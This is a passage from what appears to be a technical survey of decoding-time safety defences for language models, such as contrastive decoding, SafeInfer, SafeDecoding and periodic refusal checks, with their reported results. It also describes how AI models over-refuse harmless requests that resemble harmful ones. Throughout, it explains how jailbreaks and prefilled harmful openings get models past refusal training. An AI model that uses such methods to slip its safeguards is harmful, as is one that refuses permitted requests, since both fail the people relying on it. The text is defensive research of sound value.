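*Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces both written prompts with trained ones. A model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. Training adjusts those numbers directly and leaves the model's parameters fixed. The resulting "soft prompts" need not correspond to any words.

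ChatGPT wrote 100 harmless and 100 harmful instructions, and a Llama 2 model without safety training gave three replies to each. One soft prompt was trained to make refusals of the harmful instructions more likely and compliance less likely. The other was trained to do the opposite. Both were also trained on replies to the harmless instructions, so that they would not disturb ordinary answers. Training took under three minutes per model on one A100 processor. Unlike a written prompt, a soft prompt requires access to the model's internals.

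At α = 0.5 and with greedy decoding, Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on five sets of 100 harmful requests. These are the average shares of harmless replies, as judged by ChatGPT:

| Method | Harmless replies |
|---|---|
| Written safe prompt, no subtraction | 71.4% |
| Subtracting the model with no system prompt | 85.4% |
| Subtracting the model with a written harmful prompt | 84.4% |
| Both prompts trained | 92.4% |

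The model worked no better as an anti-expert with a written harmful prompt than with no prompt, which again suggests that the contrast mainly strengthens the safe prompt. Weakly trained models gained the most from trained prompts. Bloom 7B rose from 41.6% to 75.6%. Vicuna 13B rose from 92.2% to 97.2%, slightly less than it gained from subtracting the model with no prompt.

Zhao and colleagues tried different combinations of prompts and found that the two models with no safety training needed a safe prompt. When they subtracted the trained harmful prompt from these models without giving them a safe prompt, only 10–23% of the replies were harmless. These models tend to comply with or without the harmful prompt, so the difference contains little that favours refusing. Subtracting the same harmful prompt from a written safe prompt raised the share of harmless replies to 82–97%.

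The method also helped against two jailbreaks on Mistral 7B. The share of harmless replies rose from 21% to 75% when users asked the model to play an amoral character, and from 44% to 96% when they forbade words that refusals usually contain. Zhao and colleagues argue that the trained harmful prompt is a kind of jailbreak, so subtracting it counteracts the attack.

The evidence on usefulness is more limited, since it comes from testing three small models on 100 prompts from each of two datasets. Two of the models kept their win rates against an older OpenAI model, but Guanaco 7B's win rate fell from 92% to 85%.

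### How plain subtraction flattens the probabilities

Both prompt methods use the same formula as CARE:

expert logits − α × anti-expert logits

Suppose the two models give every token the same logit. For a token with logit z, the subtraction gives z − αz, or (1 − α) × z. Every gap between token logits shrinks by the same factor, even though the models' outputs are identical. At α = 1, every logit is zero and all tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely.

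When the models disagree, the same expression can be rearranged as

(1 − α) × [expert + α/(1 − α) × (expert − anti-expert)]

The part in square brackets is the general rule with a weight of α/(1 − α). The factor in front acts like a temperature of 1/(1 − α). An α of 0.75, for example, gives a weight of 3 and a temperature of 4.

Temperature doesn't affect greedy decoding, because multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest. With α below 1, the prompt methods therefore behave exactly like the general rule under greedy decoding. At α = 1.1 the multiplier is negative, so where the models agree, the least likely token gets the highest score. Zhong and colleagues found that Alpaca's CValues score peaked at α = 0.7 and deteriorated at 1.1.

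The problem shows up during sampling. Suppose only one token makes sense next, both models score it 15 points above each of 50,000 others, and the software samples from the whole vocabulary.

| α | Equivalent weight | Equivalent temperature | Probability of the sensible token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 98.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.5% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 0.09% |
| 1 | no finite value | no finite value | 0.002% |

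The form that Liu and colleagues used for the toxic model alone avoids this:

(1 + α) × expert − α × anti-expert

If both sets of logits equal z, the result is (1 + α)z − αz = z, so the probabilities stay the same at any weight α. Perplexity still doubled in the experiment, so something other than flattening the probabilities can also damage the text.

### CARE's pilot study

The pilot study in *CARE* (2025) used the plain form with sampling. The expert was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its uncensored copy ran under almost the same reverse prompt as in ROSE. The researchers tested α values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. A classifier marked replies as harmful or not, and GPT-4o compared their quality with that of its own replies to produce a win rate.

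Raising α from 0 to 1, the strongest setting, reduced the share of harmful replies from 12.28% to 6.55%. On prompts whose replies were already harmless, the quality score fell from 64.5 to nearly 0. Some of the apparent gain in safety may therefore come from replies becoming unusable.

The derivation predicts a collapse at α = 1, where the logits on which the models agree cancel out. Only the difference between the models then determines the token probabilities, as if the general rule had an infinite weight. At lower values of α, the study's sampling settings would have hidden much of the flattening, because they allowed only the 20 highest-scoring tokens and used a temperature of 0.7. In the example above, the sensible token would keep about 92% of the probability at α = 0.75, and a further filter on unlikely tokens would remove the others. At α = 1, the filter has no shared ranking of tokens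 to use.

The study did not include the form whose multipliers add up to 1, so its results can't separate the damage caused by flattening from the damage caused by a large weight on a noisy difference. They are strong evidence against plain subtraction at high α, but weaker evidence against anti-experts in general.

The researchers concluded that subtraction should apply only where there is something to correct. Their system holds back the newest 40 tokens while a guard model checks the reply. If the guard flags it, the system deletes those tokens and rewrites them with subtraction on, up to five times. At α = 1 this gave 4.57% harmful replies and a quality score of 49.63, because most of the text was generated without subtraction. The same classifier served as the guard and the final judge of harm, which favours the method. Asking the model to write a short self-criticism at the flagged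 point, without subtraction, was about as safe (4.53%) and gave better text (55.95).

### SafeInfer's two phases

*Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) offers another remedy for flattening, which is to divide the combined logits by the sum of the multipliers. For plain subtraction this means dividing by 1 − α, which restores the original probabilities wherever the models agree. It doesn't work at α = 1, where the divisor is zero.

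They also introduced a union operation, which takes the higher of two models' probabilities for each token and rescales the result. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) built a safety method on this operation in *SAFEINFER*.

The first phase makes safe replies more likely by adding a vector to the model's internal state. To build the vector, the researchers give the model about 100 prompts, each containing ten examples of a harmful question and a safe answer. They average the activity of certain components across these prompts and combine the averages. When a user sends a request, the software adds the vector, multiplied by one half, at the ninth layer.

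The second phase needs a separate harmful model. Banerjee and colleagues made one by training a model from the same family on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The software forms the union of this model and the steered one, then subtracts 0.99 times the union from the steered model.

A multiplier so close to 1 would flatten the text badly without the division. Banerjee and colleagues write their formula without it, but Dekoninck and colleagues' notation leaves the division implicit. With it, the rule has two cases:

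- If the steered model gives a token a higher probability than the harmful model does, the token keeps its original probability, apart from rescaling.
- If the harmful model gives the token a higher probability, the method multiplies the steered probability by (steered ÷ harmful)^99.

In the second case, the method almost bans the word. If the steered model gives "Sure" 30% and the harmful model gives it 60%, the multiplier is one half to the power of 99, which is effectively zero. A harmless word with 50% and 55% also nearly disappears, because its multiplier is below 1 in 10,000. The method has less effect when both models are almost certain of a word, which may be why predictable text survives. A word with 98% and 98.5% ends up at about 97%, even if the steered model gives every alternative a higher probability than the harmful model does.

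GPT-4 judged the replies, and agreed with human judges in more than 93% of the cases they checked. The attack success rates for Llama 2 7B chat and Mistral 7B Instruct were:

| Test | Llama 2 alone | First phase only | Second phase only | Both phases | Mistral alone | Mistral, both phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 20.0% | 14.6% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 65.0% | 21.5% |
| HEx-PHI | 49.1% | 23.6% | 5.5% | 3.6% | 59.1% | 34.6% |
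| TechHazardQA | 43.0% | 45.6% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 72.4% | 48.3% |
| HarmEval | 21.6% | 14.6% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 35.1% | 29.1% |

Most of the improvement on Llama 2 came from the subtraction. The first phase alone had mixed results, and adding it to the subtraction slightly worsened the results on AdvBench. Against five jailbreak methods on AdvBench prompts, the full system cut Llama 2's attack success rate from 29–52% to 0–7%. Accuracy fell only from 46.9% to 46.5% on MMLU, and by a similarly small amount on arithmetic.

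The HarmEval result is less reliable than the others. Banerjee and colleagues wrote that dataset and trained the harmful model on questions from it. They then appear to have tested on all of its roughly 550 questions, including the training questions. But Llama 2's results on the other datasets are also good, so this overlap can't explain the whole improvement.

SafeInfer has to keep the harmful model in memory and run it for every token. Speculative decoding reduces the extra time this takes, and Dekoninck and colleagues report up to 64% fewer model calls across formulas of this kind.

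### What else the anti-expert knows

Multipliers that add up to 1 leave shared knowledge untouched. The trouble starts when the harmful model is more confident about something true.

Suppose a user asks what never to mix with ammonia. The safety-tuned model tends to hedge, while the harmful model has learned to answer bluntly. (The numbers are invented.)

| First word | Safety-tuned model | Harmful model | After subtraction at α = 1 |
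|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach | 70% | 95% | 22% |
| Many | 25% | 4% | 67% |
| Water | 5% | 1% | 11% |

The general rule penalises "Bleach" because the harmful model gives it a high probability, although it is the correct and safest answer. A vague opening gains the most probability, and the wrong answer's share more than doubles. The subtraction cannot distinguish confidence due to harmful training from confidence due to knowledge. Harmless questions on dangerous subjects are especially prone to this error because the two models differ most on those subjects.

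Extra subtraction can also be useful. An anti-expert prompted to give false answers may favour false words, so steering away from it could make replies more accurate. Which effect is larger depends on how the anti-expert was made. Testing only with harmful requests would not reveal either effect.

### Harms it did not learn

An anti-expert can steer generation away from a token only if it assigns that token a higher probability than the expert does. The toxic model in DExperts was trained on openly abusive comments. It and the non-toxic model would assign about the same probability to a calm, polite explanation of a fraud, so subtracting one from the other would barely change how likely the combined model is to generate it. A reverse prompt covers more kinds of harm because it uses whatever the chat model already associates with breaking rules.

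SafeInfer's results by topic give a rough idea of how well a small training set generalizes to other topics. HarmEval has categories for malware and fraud, but none for biotechnology or nuclear technology. On Llama 2, the attack success rate fell from 47% to 3% for cybersecurity questions, from 52% to 11% for biotechnology, and from 53% to 11% for nuclear technology and terrorism. But the rate for chemical and biological weapons, which also had no category of their own, fell from 30% to 3%, so the harmful model had evidently learned something more general than its training topics.

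The wording of the requests mattered more. When Banerjee and colleagues phrased them as instructions for writing a computer function, the full system still let through 25% of the biotechnology requests and 12% of the cybersecurity requests.

Subtracting a harmful model can also have little effect on topics that its training data covers. Mistral gave harmful answers to 52% of HarmEval's malware questions before the subtraction and 48% after, even though the harmful model's training data came from the same dataset. One possible reason is that Mistral already complied so often that its harmful copy differed little from it, as with the unprompted models that Zhao and colleagues tested.

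Subtraction can even make a refusal less likely, if the harmful model refuses more readily than the expert. For example, a harmful model that has learned little about a subject may fall back on a refusal it learned earlier and give "Sorry" a probability of 60% where the expert gives it 50%. This is a realistic risk, because Alpaca 7B still gave harmless replies to about a quarter of DangerousQA under the reverse prompt. A developer therefore needs to check that the anti-expert gives harmful replies to each kind of request it is supposed to guard against.

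## Adjusting only the first tokens of a reply

Most of the methods so far run a second model, or the same model twice, for every token of a reply. Much of that computation may be unnecessary, because a reply that refuses a request usually does so in its first few words. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore adjusts only the first two tokens and lets the original model write the rest. The method blocked most of the jailbreaks of its time with little extra computation, but it offers almost no protection against harm that starts later in the reply.

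### Why the opening matters so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". The researchers then made base models, which have no refusal training, start their replies with similar words. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions with no forced opening, 14.4% when it had to start with "I apologize", and 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". In ordinary text, people rarely write such an opening and then provide what they just refused, so even a base model tends to continue the refusal.

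Safety training can make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its replies. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. When they compared chat models with their base models on prewritten harmful answers, the KL divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. A model with deep safety alignment could still refuse after beginning a harmful answer.

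Ordinary training gives a model little practice at refusing after a harmful opening, because people who write example replies do not write replies that make this switch. A model that has learned to open with a refusal also rarely produces a harmful opening for later training to penalise. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the first token of a harmful reply has probability 0 and every later token has probability 1. The whole reply then has probability 0, but anyone who gets the model past the first token will get the rest of it.

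Further training also does the most damage at the start of a reply. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples. After six updates, the attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the token probabilities had changed most there. In a longer run, a penalty that mainly kept the first five tokens close to the original model held the rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. When the training data were harmless dialogue summaries, the rate was 3.2% with the penalty and 23.4% without it. Correcting the opening tokens alone might therefore restore much of the safety that a further-trained model has lost, at least for plainly worded requests.

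Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that save time by accepting some tokens drafted by a small model even when the large model would have chosen differently. With Qwen3 models, these systems kept on average 93% of the large model's advantage over the small one in arithmetic, but only 78% of its advantage in resisting jailbreaks. Checking the early tokens more strictly cut attack success rates by up to 92.4% and kept 99.8% of the speedup.

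### SafeDecoding step by step

Xu and colleagues noticed that after a successful jailbreak, tokens that begin a refusal are still among the likely first tokens. "Sure" may have by far the highest probability, but "Sorry" and "I" are often still near the top. Their method, SafeDecoding, is meant to make these tokens more likely than "Sure".

The method needs an expert model, which takes less than a minute to train. The researchers collected 36 harmful queries in 18 categories, had the original model answer each one twice, and used GPT-4 to keep only the clear refusals. They then used LoRA to train a copy of the model on these refusals, at most 72 examples. They avoided public datasets because training on other people's wording can greatly shift the expert's first-token probabilities, and the two models might then share few sensible tokens.

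At each of the first m positions, the software does the following:

1. It gives both models the prompt and the reply so far, and ranks each model's tokens by probability.
2. It takes the top k tokens from each list and keeps the ones that appear in both, using the smallest k that leaves at least c shared tokens.
3. For each shared token, it computes p + α(p′ − p), where p is the original model's probability and p′ is the expert's.
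4. It rescales the results and chooses a token.

After m tokens, the original model continues alone. The main experiments used m = 2, c = 5 and α = 3, with greedy decoding.

This resembles the general rule with the original model as both the steered model and the anti-expert, but it adds probabilities instead of logits. A weight of 1 gives the expert's probabilities for the shared tokens, so a weight of 3 is extrapolation. Using probabilities makes stray tokens less of a risk. If the expert raises a fragment from 0.008% to 0.16%, the fragment's log-probability rises by 3, and a large weight on the logits could then make it likely to be chosen. Its probability rises by only 0.15 percentage points, and tripling that increase still leaves it below 0.5%.

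A weight of 3 is still strong. If there are only two possible openings and the original model gives the refusal a probability near zero, the refusal gets the higher combined score whenever the expert gives it a probability above about one in six. The shared list offers some protection, because on a harmless question the original model may rank refusal words too low for them to become candidates.

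Adjusting only the first two tokens also makes stray fragments less likely. In the earlier example, a 200-token reply had a 72% chance of containing one. With only two tokens adjusted, the chance is about 1%.

### When the result is negative

Suppose a jailbreak leaves these five openings as candidates. (The numbers are invented.)

| First token | Original model | Expert | Result at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
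| Sure | 90% | 10% | −1.50 |
| Here | 4% | 2% | −0.02 |
| The | 3% | 3% | 0.03 |
| I | 2% | 25% | 0.71 |
| Sorry | 1% | 60% | 1.78 |

At this weight, a token's result is negative whenever the expert gives it less than two-thirds of the probability that the original model does. Xu and colleagues write that they "normalize" the results so that they add up to 1, but they do not discuss negative values. In this example the results already add up to 1, so dividing by the total would leave "Sure" with a probability of −150%. Greedy decoding avoids the problem because it takes the highest result, which here is "Sorry".

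A system that samples must first turn these results into probabilities. Setting negative results to zero and rescaling the rest gives "Sorry" 71%, "I" 28% and "The" 1%. Wang and colleagues, who later used the same formula, mention applying softmax instead. That gives "Sorry" 58%, but it also gives "Here" 10% and "Sure" 2%, both of which the first method leaves at zero.

Softmax would do more harm on ordinary questions. If both models give one token 96% and four others 1% each, softmax reduces the 96% to 39%, because it treats the results as logits, and 0.96 and 0.01 are close together as logits. Replacing negative results with zero would leave the 96% unchanged, so it is the better choice for sampling.

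### Five models and six attacks

Xu and colleagues tested six kinds of jailbreak. GCG adds a string of characters found by an automated search, AutoDAN evolves human-written jailbreaks, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request. DeepInception wraps the request in layers of fiction. SAP30 and Template are collections of ready-made attack prompts. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent without and with SafeDecoding:

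| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception | SAP30 | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 100 → 4 | 88 → 0 | 88 → 4 | 100 → 0 | 83 → 9 | 40 → 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 18 → 4 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Guanaco 7B | 98 → 18 | 98 → 10 | 72 → 6 | 100 → 2 | 80 → 16 | 59 → 4 |
| Falcon 7B | 90 → 8 | 82 → 0 | 72 → 12 | 96 → 0 | 88 → 7 | 62 → 8 |
| Dolphin 7B | 96 → 24 | 98 → 40 | 82 → 64 | 100 → 100 | 89 → 65 | 89 → 44 |

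The gains on Vicuna stand out because the six other defences in the comparison still let through 88–100% of the DeepInception prompts. On Dolphin, SafeDecoding only reduced the rate from 90% to 66% on one set of harmful requests and from 89% to 51% on another, even with no jailbreak. Dolphin is an uncensored model, and the researchers needed a special system prompt to get any refusals from it for training. It may rank refusal words so low that they seldom become candidates.

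These rates come from a search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Any reply that contains one counts as safe, which favors a method designed to put such phrases at the start. GPT-4 also rated how harmful the replies were, from 1 (harmless) to 5. For Vicuna under GCG, the average fell from 4.7 to 1.12, so that improvement is real. For Guanaco under DeepInception, it fell only from 4.34 to 2.54, although the attack success rate in the phrase search was just 2%. For Dolphin under the same attack, the average rose from 3.04 to 3.60.

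Wang and colleagues later tested SafeDecoding on Vicuna, using a Qwen model to judge harm. The attack success rate fell from 86% to 0% for GCG, from 80% to 4% for PAIR and from 58% to 0% for DeepInception, so the strong results on Vicuna do not depend on the phrase search.

### Helpfulness, time and settings

Vicuna's MT-Bench score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10 and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07. On a second test, with 800 varied instructions and helpfulness rated from 1 to 5, Vicuna's score fell from 4.25 to 4.07 and Llama 2's from 4.15 to 3.93. Xu and colleagues give no helpfulness scores for the other three models.

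The Vicuna expert alone scored only 3.46 on MT-Bench because it refused many harmless requests. PAIR attacks succeeded against it 18% of the time, compared with 4% for the combination. Although the expert, trained on a few dozen refusals, was a poor assistant by itself, its token probabilities were still useful for choosing the first two tokens of a reply.

After those two tokens, the original model can still answer a harmless question even if the reply opens like a refusal. Results from Wang and colleagues fit this explanation. On harmless but sensitive questions, 66% of Llama 2's replies under SafeDecoding contained a refusal phrase, but a judge counted only 28% as refusals.

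Xu and colleagues also asked the expert whether each prompt was harmful and blocked the ones it flagged. On Vicuna, this let through 70% of the AutoDAN attacks and 98% of the DeepInception attacks. Using the expert's token probabilities worked better than relying on its explicit answers.

SafeDecoding increased the average time per token by 7% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2. The percentage increase would be larger for very short replies, because the expert model has to process the whole prompt regardless of the reply's length.

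In tests on Vicuna, attacks succeeded less often as α, m and c increased, until the results levelled off at about α = 3, m = 2 and c = 7. The default c is 5, slightly below where the results levelled off. Attacks succeeded slightly more often with sampling than with greedy decoding, because sampling sometimes picked a harmful token whose probability the method had lowered but not reduced to zero. The tests measured only safety, not how higher settings affect helpfulness.

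A developer may not need a new expert for every model. Xu and colleagues trained one on Vicuna with refusals collected from several models, and it protected Llama 2 and Guanaco about as well as their own experts did.

### Harm that starts after the adjustment

In 31 of 250 replies, the model first refused a harmful request and then agreed to it. Xu and colleagues give an example in which Guanaco declines to write a layered story about designing a weapon, offers a "general overview" instead, and begins the story. The first two tokens were right, but SafeDecoding did not adjust the words that followed.

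An attacker may also be able to choose the opening of the reply, as in the prefilling attack described earlier. The model normally puts a refusal at the start, so a refusal no longer fits naturally once the opening has been written. Anyone who runs an open model can prefill a reply, and some commercial services have offered prefilling for legitimate uses. Qi and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies 42.1% of the time when prefilled with five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time with 40.

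SafeDecoding made almost no difference when Wang and colleagues tested it against forced openings. With ten forced tokens, it changed the attack success rate from 33.0% to 33.9% on Llama 2 7B and from 68.2% to 64.6% on Vicuna.

Adjusting more tokens with the same expert would probably not help much, because every reply in its training data is a refusal from the first word. Giving the expert a larger weight would not help either if it and the original model would continue a harmful opening in the same way.

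Other kinds of defence also struggle with forced openings. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compares several defences that assess the prompt before the reply begins. Forced openings were the most successful attack against all of them, with success rates of 28–75%. One method of steering a Llama model's internal state raised the attack's success rate from 53% to 75%.

### An expert trained to recover

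Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to recover from harmful openings, using 256 harmful requests that each had a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time they trained the model to refuse immediately, and otherwise to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The resulting training text is unnatural because it can switch mid-sentence from an instruction to "I cannot fulfill your request". To preserve the model's usefulness, they also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its original answers.

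The success rate of attacks that force the opening of a reply fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when five tokens were forced, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when 40 were. The success rate of GCG attacks also fell, from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests. The model's win rate on general instructions fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, the method that Wang and colleagues tested with TinyLlama, gives this training only to the small expert. It switches to a safer mode, with more weight on the expert, when too few of the expert's drafted tokens in a group of seven are accepted. In its normal mode, if none of the large model's top-ranked tokens is on the list that both models share, the system uses the large model's own list instead. This protects ordinary answers that the expert could not have written.

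The switching threshold starts at 0.6. If five of the first seven drafted tokens are kept, the share is 0.71 and the system stays in its current mode. If only four are kept, the share is 0.57 and the system switches to the safer mode. (The appendix reverses this comparison, but the main text and diagram are clear.) Each time the system stays in the same mode, the threshold falls by 0.1, because the two models tend to agree more as a reply grows. A switch resets the threshold to 0.6.

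These are the attack success rates after 40 forced tokens:

| Large model | No defence | SafeDecoding | Small recovering expert | Large model trained to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.6% | 33.3% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 27.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% | not tested |
| Vicuna 7B | 65.8% | 65.2% | 14.6% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2% | not tested | 4.7% | 2.4% |

Using the small expert worked about as well as training the large model, and it barely changed how often Llama 2 7B refused harmless requests. With a 1B Llama 3.2 model as the expert, Llama 3.1's arithmetic score dropped from 81.8 to 75.2. Training the large model directly reduced the score to 10.3, but this was probably due to a problem with that particular training run, since Qi and colleagues lost little usefulness with a similar training method.

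The falling threshold makes the system less able to respond to harm later in a reply, because it reaches zero after six groups, or 42 tokens, without a switch. After that, the system could return to its safer mode only if the large model's side of the combination rejected every drafted token in a group, and perhaps not even then. The forced openings in the tests put the harmful material before the first generated token, when the system is most sensitive. A reply that starts harmlessly and turns harmful after a few paragraphs would be a harder test, because the expert still influences the output at that stage but only at the lower weight.

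### Penalising the base model's preferences at every token

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that safety training is incomplete because the training signal is weaker at later positions, so the model keeps more of the base model's habits there. To find those habits, they look for tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-tuned model does.

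During generation, their method subtracts from each such token's logit

α × (base logit − safety-tuned logit)

and leaves the other tokens alone. This is the general rule with the safety-tuned model as both steered model and expert and the base model as anti-expert, but it uses only the part of the logit difference that lowers scores. "Sorry" becomes more likely because its competitors lose ground. A stray fragment that the safety-tuned model happens to favour gets no direct boost, which avoids one cause of broken text. The software applies the penalty throughout the reply.

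The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the first four tokens of a compliant reply already in place. The attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on nine standard tests changed as follows:

| Test | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, science | 52.0 | 52.7 |
| ARC-Challenge, science | 81.8 | 82.1 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 84.1 | 84.4 |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 59.1 | 58.8 |
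| Winogrande, pronouns | 73.8 | 74.0 |
| MMLU, academic knowledge | 68.0 | 66.8 |
| ToxiGen, recognising toxic text | 53.3 | 48.6 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| TruthfulQA, misconceptions | 45.6 | 46.3 |

Only the ToxiGen score changed by more than about one point. But most of these tests are multiple choice, and the only other evidence on usefulness comes from short trivia answers. A penalty could make a 500-word explanation much worse without affecting any of these scores. The paper doesn't report the quality of long replies or over-refusal for this experiment, and it doesn't give a value for α.

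The KL divergence gives a reason to check. Without the penalty, the divergence between the safety-tuned model and the base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 later on, as Qi and colleagues would predict. With the penalty, it fell from about 10 to about 6. In natural logarithms, a divergence of 6 means the method typically makes the tokens it favours about 400 times as likely as the base model does, compared with 1.6 times at a divergence of 0.5.

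Bach and colleagues take the higher divergence as a sign that safe behaviour now extends along the reply. They may be right, but divergence measures only how much the predictions differ, and broken text would also raise it. A fluent refusal shouldn't need such a large divergence throughout, since even a base model will usually continue a refusal once it has begun.

Most of the tokens that the base model favoured were punctuation, formatting marks and common words, not harmful terms. It favoured more tokens in harmful contexts, with about 45 at the earliest positions compared with 30 in harmless contexts. The gap narrowed later in the reply, to 35 against 25. The method will therefore penalise many tokens in an ordinary answer, and some of them may be appropriate punctuation.

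### Whether adjusting every token is worth it

The two experiments show that adjusting later tokens can defeat forced openings that SafeDecoding cannot. Wang and colleagues trained an expert to refuse late in a reply, while Bach and colleagues amplified whatever safety signal the ordinary safety-tuned model still had at later tokens. The second approach needs no new expert, but it should weaken as the harmful opening gets longer and the models' predictions become more alike.

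The test with four forced tokens cannot show how quickly that happens. Given the full prepared opening and no defence, the same Llama model gave harmful replies 90.1% of the time. Bach and colleagues report results against this stronger attack only for a trained-in version of the defence.

That version also avoids running two models for every token. The training target mixes the logits at λ = 1.2, a mild extrapolation beyond the safety-tuned model, with an extra penalty on the tokens that the base model favours. Training on this target reduced the rate from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1 and from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen2.5-7B. MMLU scores changed by less than one point on all three. A developer who can retrain the model therefore has little reason to apply the adjustment during every reply.

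Training can further strengthen the signal at later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training that, on average across three models, suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form. A larger difference between the two models at those positions would also provide a stronger signal for methods that combine their outputs.

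A model trained to recover from a harmful start can still fail to do so late in a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2 9B after 500 tokens of a harmful reply. Across four sets of requests, the ordinary model refused to continue at most 1.3% of the time, while a version trained to recover refused 47–61% of the time. An expert with the same training would probably also become less reliable as a harmful reply gets longer, and mixing in its predictions at every position would then not be enough.

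*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) also points out that steering during generation often changes replies that would have been safe anyway. Some newer methods try to intervene only when needed. *SecDecoding*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, uses disagreement between a small base model and a small safety-tuned one as the signal to intervene, and *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model* (2026) uses a single neuron to control when an expert intervenes.

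Zhang, Estornell and colleagues instead make use of shallow alignment. Every 100 tokens or so, their system makes a temporary copy of the conversation, inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. The marker puts the model back in the position where its refusal training is strongest. If the model refuses, the system stops the reply. Otherwise, the system discards the copy and continues the reply.

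Claude Sonnet 4 alone refused less than 25% of the time after 100 forced tokens, but with these checks it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500. *J-Anchor* (2026), a more recent defence against forced openings, also relies on the marker for the assistant's turn. Periodic checks add at most about 20 tokens of work for every 100 and need no second model, which would have to run on every token. However, up to 100 tokens of harmful text could reach the user between checks.

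## Whether harmless requests still get useful answers

These methods mostly preserve useful answers to ordinary instructions, but often fail to do so on harmless requests that look like harmful ones. In principle, the expert and the anti-expert should both favour answering any harmless request. Their logits should then nearly match, so adding a multiple of the difference should barely change the steered model's text.

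### Small differences on borderline questions

Suppose the logit difference favours "Sorry" over "Sure" by only 0.5. At a weight of 3, this multiplies the odds of a refusal by about 4.5. If the steered model had a 1% chance of refusing a recipe question, that chance would rise to about 4%, while a 30% chance of refusing a question about killing a frozen program would rise to about 66%.

Tuned and untuned models also differ in format, length and caution, as seen in the words that proxy-tuning promoted. A large weight can therefore make a harmless answer vaguer or more formulaic without turning it into a refusal.

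An expert that reacts to alarming words regardless of their meaning is the more serious problem. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, took trivia questions that seven chat models never refused. They replaced a random word with a label such as "[unethical]" and told the model which word the label stood for. Llama 2 7B then refused every question in one set, GPT-3.5 refused 76% and GPT-4 refused 10%.

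The researchers also measured how much the word "kill" contributed when Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B classified a sentence as safe or unsafe. It contributed about as much in questions about killing a computer process as in questions about killing a person, and more when the system prompt stressed safety. If only the expert gives the word similar weight in both contexts, the logit difference will favour refusing harmless questions.

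### SafeDecoding on harmless prompts

SafeDecoding reduced helpfulness only a little in its own paper, but those tests used ordinary instructions. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested SafeDecoding on Llama 3.1 8B with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Their own method, refusal-gated decoding, has the model begin a greedy reply. If that reply is a refusal, the software returns it; otherwise, it discards the reply and samples normally. This method's results are therefore close to those of the model without a safety expert.

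| Prompt set | Harmful refused, gated | Harmful refused, SafeDecoding | Harmless answered, gated | Harmless answered, SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 92.3% | 99.7% | 86.4% | 33.9% |
| XSTest | 96.3% | 98.1% | 86.5% | 56.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 75.7% | 93.4% | 91.9% | 70.9% |

JailbreakBench matches its harmful requests with harmless ones on the same themes. On this benchmark, SafeDecoding raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by 7 percentage points but lowered the answer rate for harmless ones by 52 points. The two changes were closer in size on WildJailbreak, at 18 and 21 points.

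The unusually high temperature of 2.0 probably isn't the main cause of these figures. SafeDecoding chose its two adjusted tokens greedily, and its replies on JailbreakBench were also unusually short at a temperature of 1.0, because so many were refusals. A better reason for caution is that Howard and colleagues used the official expert for Llama 3, not one trained for Llama 3.1, so some of the difference between the two models may have been unrelated to safety.

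### Subtracting the refusal signal

Shi and colleagues proposed the opposite correction, Self-Contrastive Decoding or SelfCD. It runs one model with and without a system prompt that stresses safety, treats the difference as a refusal signal, and subtracts it:

new scores = scores with the safety prompt − α × (scores with the prompt − scores without it)

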